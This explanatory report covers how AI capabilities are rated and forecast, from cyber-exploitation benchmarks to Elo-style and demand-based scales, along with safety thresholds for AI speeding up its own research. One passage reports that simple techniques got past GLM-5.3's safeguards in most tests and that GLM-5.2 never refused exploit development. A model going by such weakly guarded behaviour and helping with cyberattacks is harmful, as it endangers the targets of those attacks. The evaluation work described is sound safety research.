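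Saturated tests helped cause a public dispute about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had called it a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons for the disagreement. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used the stronger April version, but on benchmarks where both models were near the maximum score.

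Newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the two. In these tests, a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch then estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Before those benchmarks existed, evaluators could not have measured the gap with a rating, however many models they tested.

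Setting the maximum score also takes judgment. ExploitGym guesses that only 60–70% of the flaws it includes allow a full attack, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeded on 52% of the flaws would then score 80%, which nearly quadruples its odds of success. Epoch found that its results were not sensitive to the exact ceiling, so long as it was at least 50%, but the choice might matter more as models' scores approach the ceiling.

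### Separate scores for cyberattacks

The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a rise in it is only indirect evidence about cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch built a Cyber ECI by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. It also publishes scores for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

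Epoch rescales these scores so that each subject advances at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can still show a sudden jump in one subject, or that one company's models are unusually good at it, but Epoch warns against using them to compare long-run progress between subjects. For example, if models had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else for five years, the mathematics score would not show it.

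CAISI instead fits a separate cyber scale in Elo points. Separate scales are an improvement, but cyber ability still combines several skills. In the July results, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles. Most of the tests in the Cyber ECI measure whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. Finding an unknown flaw is a different skill, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

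Some of the numbers behind a cyber rating are estimates too. DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, its only published cyber score in the May report, came from a subset of the tasks, and CAISI used the Rasch model to estimate its results on the rest. This is sensible if DeepSeek's strengths are spread evenly across the tasks, as the Rasch model assumes, but these estimates cannot show an unusual strength or weakness on the tasks DeepSeek never attempted.

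Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best example of what a cyber rating leaves out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it on the same kind of scale. Kimi K3's rating had a wider confidence interval than other models' because it was based only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench.

ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. For someone deciding whether a model can take over a machine, this difference matters more than the overall score, because points for many early stages could make up for never reaching the last one.

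A second test gave a different impression. The evaluators had Kimi K3 carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, starting with initial access and facing no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An evaluator with only the ExploitBench results might have concluded that Kimi K3 could not carry out a serious attack from start to finish. Any weighted average of the two tests would hide the difference between their results.

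Cyber ratings also don't measure how readily a model helps people who ask for it, so two models with equal ratings can pose very different risks. GLM-5.3, released in August, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model CAISI had assessed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, though CAISI had also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits.

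Giving each model several scores would at least preserve such differences. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces Epoch's single capability score with four, a change prompted by an attempt to place people on the scale. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score can't rank people above models on one test and below them on the other.

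### Rating every test case

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates models and individual test cases together, using the formula from chess. Every match is between a model and a test case. Where a task allows partial success, the result can be any number between 0 and 1, much as a draw in chess counts as half a win. The paper applies the system to six datasets covering images, language and actions such as driving, each with between 7 and 20 models or people.

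The ratings change after each match, as in Elo, but each rating also has an uncertainty estimate, as in the Glicko system. The more uncertain a rating is, the more each result changes it. This avoids the endless fluctuation that a fixed K-factor causes.

Because every test case has a rating, Sun and colleagues can estimate how far a model is from mastering a whole dataset. They define mastery by the model's expected score on the hardest case. Under Elo's formula, a model must be rated 382 points above that case to have a 90% chance of passing it, and 798 points above it for a 99% chance. Evaluators could apply the same calculation to the steps of a cyberattack.

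The estimate is least reliable for test cases that no model has passed, which are the ones that matter most. We know only that such a test case is harder than the others, just as an undefeated player's record sets no upper limit on the player's strength. Its rating depends heavily on the starting value the system gave it and on how many models have failed it. The distance to mastery would therefore be measured against the least certain rating in the dataset.

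In AGI-Elo, a test case's difficulty rating also depends entirely on the models that attempt it. If most of these models are good at mathematics but poor at reading diagrams, a simple diagram will be rated harder than a difficult equation. Adding models that read diagrams better would then change the ratings of both test cases and models.

### Describing what a task demands

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, avoids this dependence by rating a task's difficulty before any model attempts it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues defined 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields, and described each level from 0 to 5 or more. On most knowledge dimensions, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to undergraduate study, and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and the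 researchers compared a sample of its ratings with people's.

A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other dimension. Since the written descriptions set the difficulty, adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. A score of 4 in natural sciences also means that a model can answer about half of the questions that require undergraduate knowledge of the subject, which can't be inferred from an ECI score of 140.

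This stability does not make the steps on ADeLe's scales equal in size. The volume dimension comes close, because at most steps a competent person would need ten times as long. For the other dimensions, there is no evidence that the steps are equal. The step from high-school to undergraduate knowledge, for example, may be larger or smaller than the step from undergraduate to graduate knowledge.

ADeLe can also attribute a failure to the wrong skill. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural sciences. A model with ability 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail because it is too weak in natural sciences. But the method assigns each question to its most demanding dimension, so the failure lowers the model's formal sciences score and leaves its natural sciences score unchanged. ADeLe is therefore most likely to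 misdescribe models with very uneven abilities, which are the models a safety evaluator most needs to notice.

This approach is attractive for dangerous tasks because evaluators could describe the demands of each step of an attack or laboratory procedure and predict which models could manage it, without running the procedure. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand levels predicted success on individual questions at least about as well as other methods, and held up better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But the first version contains no question above level 5. The best models have already passed that level, so their scores are extrapolations. The questions are also text only and involve no tools, while breaking into a network takes hours of trying commands and reacting to the results.

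## Forecasting from rating trends

Forecasters use rating trends to predict results that people will later measure, such as the share of hacking challenges the best model will solve next January. They also use them to describe how fast AI is progressing, for example by concluding that it is improving twice as fast because a rating is rising twice as fast. Anyone can check the prediction in January, but the claim about speed is harder to check because it depends on whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

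### From release date to rating to score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task, would perform about a year later. They forecast performance on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix; Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges; and a benchmark of AI research tasks.

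They first fitted a straight line to the Arena ratings of leading models by release date. The line rose by about 159 points a year and reached about 1,470 at the start of 2026. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converted an Arena rating into a benchmark score. They used release dates because a formula based on the training compute of one model family would miss improvements in training methods and so predict scores that were too low.

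Suppose agents rated 1,400 solve half the tasks on a benchmark, and each extra 100 rating points triple the odds of success. A model rated 1,470 should then solve 68% of the tasks. If the best model is rated 1,520 instead, it should solve 79%. A 50-point error in the first step therefore changes the predicted score by 11 percentage points.

Pimpale and colleagues tested several methods on 38 models whose scores were already known. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release dates, 9.5 when they went through Arena ratings, and 8.2 when they went through the first principal component of benchmark scores. They chose Arena ratings for their main forecasts despite the larger error. Arena rates nearly every leading model, while the component requires each model to have taken the same set of tests. The 38 models had taken ordinary question-and-answer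 benchmarks, so the test did not measure how well the methods worked for agents.

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts in pairs because an agent's score depends on the tools and prompts it is given. For the lower forecast, they assumed a basic setup, and for the higher one, they assumed that developers had worked to get the best performance out of the model. They warned that both might be too low because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

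### What the models reached

| Benchmark and setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Result from a model released by then |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, basic | 54% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified, optimised | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench, basic | 55% | 55% |
| Cybench, optimised | 66% | 89% |

The basic forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too low. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 76.4% of the tasks in tests that gave every model the same minimal software and only a command line. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a similar ranking that Willison reproduced in February 2026.

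The optimised forecast was 6 points too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% as of February. Pimpale and colleagues had expected careful setup to add 33 points, but it added only about 5. Developers had probably trained the newer models to use tools well without much help.

The Cybench results are harder to compare. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, which matches the basic forecast exactly. Anthropic reports 89% for Opus 4.5, released two months later, but on only 35 of the 40 challenges. Some of the difference must come from the model and some from the test. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 37 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. This raises scores, since a model that solves a challenge 30%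 of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. The 89% for Opus 4.5 is a single-attempt success rate, so it is not inflated in this way, and it is well above even the optimised forecast.

The two optimised forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, although both relied on the same predicted Arena rating. An error in that rating would have pushed both the same way, so at least one of the curves that converted ratings into scores must have been wrong. By mid-2025, leading models were rated above the trend line, which should have made both forecasts too low. GPT-5 scored about 1,440 where the line gave 1,406, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,455 where it gave 1,384. Arena had changed its scoring in the meantime, so some of the excess may not have been progress.

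People who forecast without this method made similar mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, respondents to a 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, close to Pimpale and colleagues' 87%. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Progress on Cybench was faster than the survey's combined forecast, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. For a developer, underestimating hacking ability is worse than overestimating coding ability, because safeguards may not be ready in time.

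### A forecast that came true late

Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in about March 2026. Inside Job's April 2026 ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's tests, even with the minimal software. The forecast might seem to have been right about the trend and only a few weeks or months early.

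However, faults in the benchmark make this difficult to judge. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 often failed them. The engineers found serious faults in about 82 of these (59.4%). Some tests accepted only solutions that used a function name the task never mentioned. If models could not pass any of the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

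Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers had found faulty. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. An S-curve that rises smoothly to 100% doesn't account for the benchmark's faults, which could have lowered scores in January, or for memorised answers, which could have raised them later.

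Cybench has since become too easy to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's subset on every attempt, so forecasting further progress on hacking would require a harder test.

### When models would match expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) also used Arena ratings to make a forecast, in this case about models' forecasting ability. It asked 17 models for the probabilities of future events and compared their accuracy with that of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the best model scored 0.122.

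Models with higher Arena ratings tended to forecast better, and a linear fit explained 47% of the variation in Brier scores. Karger and colleagues extended the line and estimated that models would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1,406, with a 95% interval from 1,346 to 1,633. The equation printed with their graph gives about 1,376 instead, but the 30-point difference is small compared with the interval. On Pimpale and colleagues' line, the leading model would reach 1,406 in August 2025, and the lower and upper ends of the interval in March 2025 and January 2027.

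GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both passed 1,406 by August 2025. In October, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model scored so far. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The central estimate had probably been too early, although GPT-5 had not yet been scored and the upper end of the interval was still far away.

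Even GPT-4.5's score overstated its skill. For questions taken from prediction markets, the models received the market's forecast, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Bastani and colleagues based their new projection on dates instead of Arena ratings. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so they projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That was about four months earlier than projected and well inside the interval.

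The original projection is harder to judge. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models. Arena does not rate systems like this, so it has no rating to compare with 1,406. We also cannot predict from a model's Arena rating how much such a system will add to the model's accuracy.

The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare them with new systems indirectly, through models that answered some of the same questions as each. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the bots 11 points behind in the first of those quarters and 20 points behind in the last,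 although Arena ratings rose throughout that year. These contests came before the systems that reached parity on ForecastBench, so they do not contradict the newer result, but they show that ratings can rise for a year without models getting closer to experts on a particular task.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The most prominent claim about the speed of progress is Epoch AI's finding that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, began to rise about 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

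The size of the speed-up depends heavily on early data. Comparing only the best-known models gives a larger speed-up than Epoch's trend. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The index rose by about 3 points a year between the first two models and by about 18 a year between the last two. But GPT-4's score has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were at the bottom of that interval, the earlier rate would be about 12 points a year, and progress would have sped up by less than 50%. Epoch's estimate is more reliable because it uses many more models, but it also relies on older models, whose scores generally have wide intervals.

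Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the claim more carefully, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, compared its predictions with the next six months of data, then added one more result and repeated the process.

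On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, usually predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine the current rate of growth. Epoch got similar results when it filled in the days between releases, so that a company releasing the same improvements in smaller steps would not appear to speed up progress.

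WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress may have sped up much less on tasks that software cannot check.

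### The tests changed at the same time

Lewis instead attributes the acceleration to a change in the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared around 2024, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without the penalty that Epoch uses to keep the slopes from becoming extreme.

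On this account, the index increasingly measured the skills that the new models were best at. A contest that scored athletes on running and swimming would show the same effect if it added several swimming events just as a generation of strong swimmers arrived. The newcomers' overall scores would jump, partly because they were better athletes and partly because swimming now counted for more. The new events would also appear to have high discrimination, because they would separate the newcomers sharply from everyone else.

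The ECI's equation can correct for sharper benchmarks if its assumed curve is right, but it cannot correct for a change in the mix of skills the benchmarks test. Lewis's figures are consistent with this account but do not prove it.

He finds a similar join between tests in METR's data. About a quarter of METR's tasks are short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that combine many actions. The time-horizon trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start progressing on the long ones. A small improvement on each action greatly raises the chance of finishing the whole job, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack, so models' scores should differ more on long tasks.

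Lewis also found an odd result that supports this part of his argument. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to a model's results on short and long tasks together. Perfect scores on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

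If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon do not independently confirm that progress accelerated, because both switched to sharper tests of reasoning when reasoning models arrived. The mathematics index has the same weakness, since its one benchmark from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than the newer ones. The WeirdML benchmark stayed the same throughout and showed no acceleration, as Lewis would expect, but that result also fits Epoch's explanations.

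Both explanations could be partly true. Training models to reason probably did speed up progress in mathematics and programming, while the new benchmarks made that progress look more general than it was. Separating their effects would require a test that covered other subjects, stayed the same for several years, and was neither too hard for the models of 2023 nor too easy for those of 2026. Epoch says the lack of benchmarks with a wide enough range limits its analysis.

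### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

A graph of the ECI looks roughly straight, with a slight bend, while a graph of METR's time horizons in hours curves steeply upwards. The graphs differ mainly in what is on the vertical axis, but people cite the first as evidence that progress is steady and the second as evidence that it is exponential.

METR's method uses nearly the same equation as the ECI. With *h* for the model's time horizon and *t* for the time the task takes a person:

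log-odds of success = slope × (log *h* − log *t*)

The logarithm of the horizon replaces the model's ability, and the logarithm of the task's length replaces its difficulty. If ability measured this way rises in equal steps, the horizon multiplies by the same factor at each step.

Lewis found that every 6 percentage points on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Here is an invented series of four models that follows this rule:

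| Share of tasks passed | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 52% | 1 hour | 2 |
| 64% | 4 hours | 4 |
| 76% | 16 hours | 6 |

The first and last columns each graph as a straight line, and the middle column as an exponential curve. The last model's gain in hours is 16 times the second model's, although both passed the same number of additional tasks.

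A linear rise in the ECI can likewise be expressed as exponential growth in the odds of solving a problem. On FrontierMath, whose slope is about 0.3 per ECI point, a 10-point rise multiplies a model's odds by about 20. Scores of 130, 140 and 150 therefore correspond to odds in the ratio of about 1 to 20 to 400.

Treating hours as amounts of capability has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. In minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the update was 1.3, compared with 8.2 for going from one minute to 293 minutes. There is still a reasonable case for using hours, because they have a true zero, anyone can understand them, and employers pay for work by the hour.

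The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired for the timings, so the same task could count as one hour or ten. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time is therefore a better summary than the number of hours, though it is still a growth rate on the logarithmic scale.

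### What the choice of scale changes

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast would stay the same on a different scale if the forecaster converted both steps to that scale. For example, if we replace Arena ratings with Bradley–Terry strengths, the leading model becomes about 2.5 times as strong each year instead of gaining 159 points. The straight line becomes an exponential and the S-curve changes shape to fit the new numbers, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified is still 54%. The actual result of 76% counts against the forecast on either scale, and a correct forecast would not have shown which scale was right.

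A forecast can depend heavily on whether the trend is extended on a linear or a logarithmic scale. For example, Opus 4.6 gained 426 minutes over Opus 4.5, or a factor of about 2.5. If the next five models each gained another 426 minutes, the last would have a time horizon of about 47 hours. If each multiplied the horizon by 2.5 instead, the last would reach more than 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Two models are far too few for a serious forecast, but results from the next few would soon show which line was closer.

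A claim that progress has accelerated yields a testable prediction only when someone connects the rating scale to a result. The ECI's equation can do this. Suppose the best model scores 8% on FrontierMath today. The equation predicts a score of about 49% in a year if the leading ECI score rises by 8 points, and 89% if it rises by 15. A forecaster who expects the faster rate to continue could publish the 89% prediction in advance, and a test on new problems of the same difficulty would show whether it was right.

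## Using ratings to trigger safety commitments

A company that uses a rating to decide when to strengthen its safeguards may discover an error only after it has released a dangerous model or held back a harmless one for months, whereas a forecaster whose prediction fails can revise the method and try again.

### Abilities, harm and rates of progress

Developers define their capability thresholds by what a model can do, how much harm it could cause, or how fast AI is progressing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that three leading companies used in policies published between April 2025 and April 2026.

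| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Ability: helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Rate: AI progress doubles |
| Google DeepMind | Harm: enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Ability: helps people with low to medium resources | Rate: AI progress speeds up substantially |
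| OpenAI | Ability: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Ability: helps novices make known weapons | Rate: a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time |

None of the thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons contains a score, so someone has to judge whether test results show the ability described, which the companies find hard. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its biological threshold as a precaution, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons. It also conceded that many existing models already gave the "significant help" described in its higher threshold for novel weapons, if the phrase is read literally. It attributed this to the wording, which it expected to change.

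Anthropic had considered a threshold for cyberattacks but dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's safety policy did not require this, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), so the decision did not depend on any threshold.

The thresholds for automated AI research compare one rate of progress with another, which requires a scale with meaningful intervals. Anthropic defines a doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would normally make in two years. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms together normally have the same effect as multiplying compute by 9 each year. Doubling the rate then means multiplying by 81 (9 × 9) in a year, so Anthropic is measuring progress on a logarithmic scale. A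 model's test results don't directly measure this combined effect, so the company has to use an index of capability and assume that equal gains on the index represent equal amounts of progress.

### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the development of better AI models. The policy it applied to Mythos Preview set the threshold at a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

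Anthropic used to check this with a set of research tasks, which are now largely too easy for Mythos Preview. In one, the model has to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. When a model failed such tasks, Anthropic could conclude that it was well short of the threshold. The tasks no longer help with the decision, because a model can pass them without having crossed the threshold.

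In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a test based on the trend in its models' scores. It built a private version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. It kept only the Claude models that had raised the company's best score, split the period at one of them, and fitted a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic calculated it with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86, just short of a doubling, to 4.3.

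The breakpoint matters so much because there are few models. Anterola and colleagues read five scores off Anthropic's graph: 122 for Claude 3 Opus, 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 145 for Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Joining these points, instead of fitting lines to all the models, gives a rough version of the test.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
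|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 44 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 54 | 3.5 |

With the earliest breakpoint, the later part includes nine months in which the best score rose by only 7 points, which dilutes the recent jump.

Anthropic acknowledged several weaknesses in the test. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the newest score, which strongly affects the later slope, had a wide error bar. Few models and benchmarks linked its internal results to Epoch's public ones. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in one place, but its conclusion says the size of the bend varied significantly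 with such changes.

### Why Anthropic decided the threshold was not crossed

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence was that the gains it could identify came from human research. In interviews, the people responsible for those gains reported no significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers have to rely on Anthropic's account.

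Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is a backward-looking measure. Any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from its predecessors, so the ratio cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of later models. This is true, but it is also a serious fault in the test, because a model that crossed the threshold could be in use for a whole development cycle before the slope reflected its effect.

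A third argument was that Mythos Preview made technical staff about four times as productive as they would be without AI, by their own estimates, which varied widely. Anthropic replied that research does not speed up by the same factor, because testing promising ideas still takes large amounts of compute. It estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's estimate of that power.

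Finally, some staff claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits that checking only positive claims introduces some bias, since it would miss contributions nobody had noticed.

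Anthropic based its decision mainly on everyday experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

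The slope ratio could not trigger anything in this process by itself. Anthropic values it mainly for ruling out danger, because if overall progress has not accelerated, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating it. But if growth in compute slowed while AI's contribution increased, the two effects could cancel out and leave the trend straight.

### Two companies above their trend lines

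An outside assessment in November 2026 attributed a larger role to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic may still have been right in April, since METR had seven more months of evidence.

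Whether such a speed-up crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on the baseline. The April 2026 policy compares the actual rate of progress with the rate expected without significant AI contributions. Suppose progress has doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.4 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the rate by 2/1.4, or about 1.43. Under the policy's wording, this is not a doubling, even though progress is twice as fast as before.

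Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was more reassuring, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

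Anthropic and Google DeepMind each found a new model above the trend and attributed the excess to something other than AI. Each may have been right. But when a trigger depends on the cause of a rise, the people best placed to judge that cause work for the company the trigger would constrain. Besides the index, an outside auditor would need at least records of how much compute the company used, how many researchers it employed, and what they used AI for.

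### A trigger at five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies use the same trigger, which is met when AI progress, as measured by the ECI, is at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The trigger does not depend on what caused the acceleration. They would like evidence that AI was responsible, but argue that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards anyway because it also makes other risks arrive sooner.

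The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, but it can also match Anthropic's. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, also one year more than usual.

A company's current rate is the number of points its new model has gained on an earlier one, divided by the time between the two releases, which must be at least three months. This rate is compared with a baseline from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a moving baseline would hide how much progress had sped up overall. If the pace doubled every year, each year would look only twice as fast as the last, even after progress had reached eight times its original speed.

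At a baseline of 15 points a year, a normal quarter adds just under 4 points, and the trigger requires about 19. A 19-point gain is nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out more than 13 months apart. On FrontierMath, where the slope is about 0.3 per point, it would raise a model's score from 8% to 96%.

Mythos Preview would not have set off the trigger. It scored 16 points above Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio was 3.3 when measured from Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

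However, the result depends heavily on which months are used as the baseline. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a period outside the proposed baseline, scores rose by only about 9 points a year, and Mythos Preview's rate was 4.7 times that. Measurement error also affects the baseline. Epoch AI gives Claude 3 Opus a score of 126.5, with a range from 122.1 to 128.9. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, a one-year baseline of 15 points would become about 19, and the trigger would require a gain of 24 points in a quarter instead of 19.

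Even when everyone agrees on the baseline and on which model is better, the shape of the scale can determine whether the trigger fires. Suppose, for simplicity, that an index uses only one benchmark. The best model scores 50%, and three months of normal progress would raise the top score to 60%, but a model released three months later scores 89%.

| Curve | Gain in a normal quarter | New model's gain | Ratio |
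|---|---|---|---|
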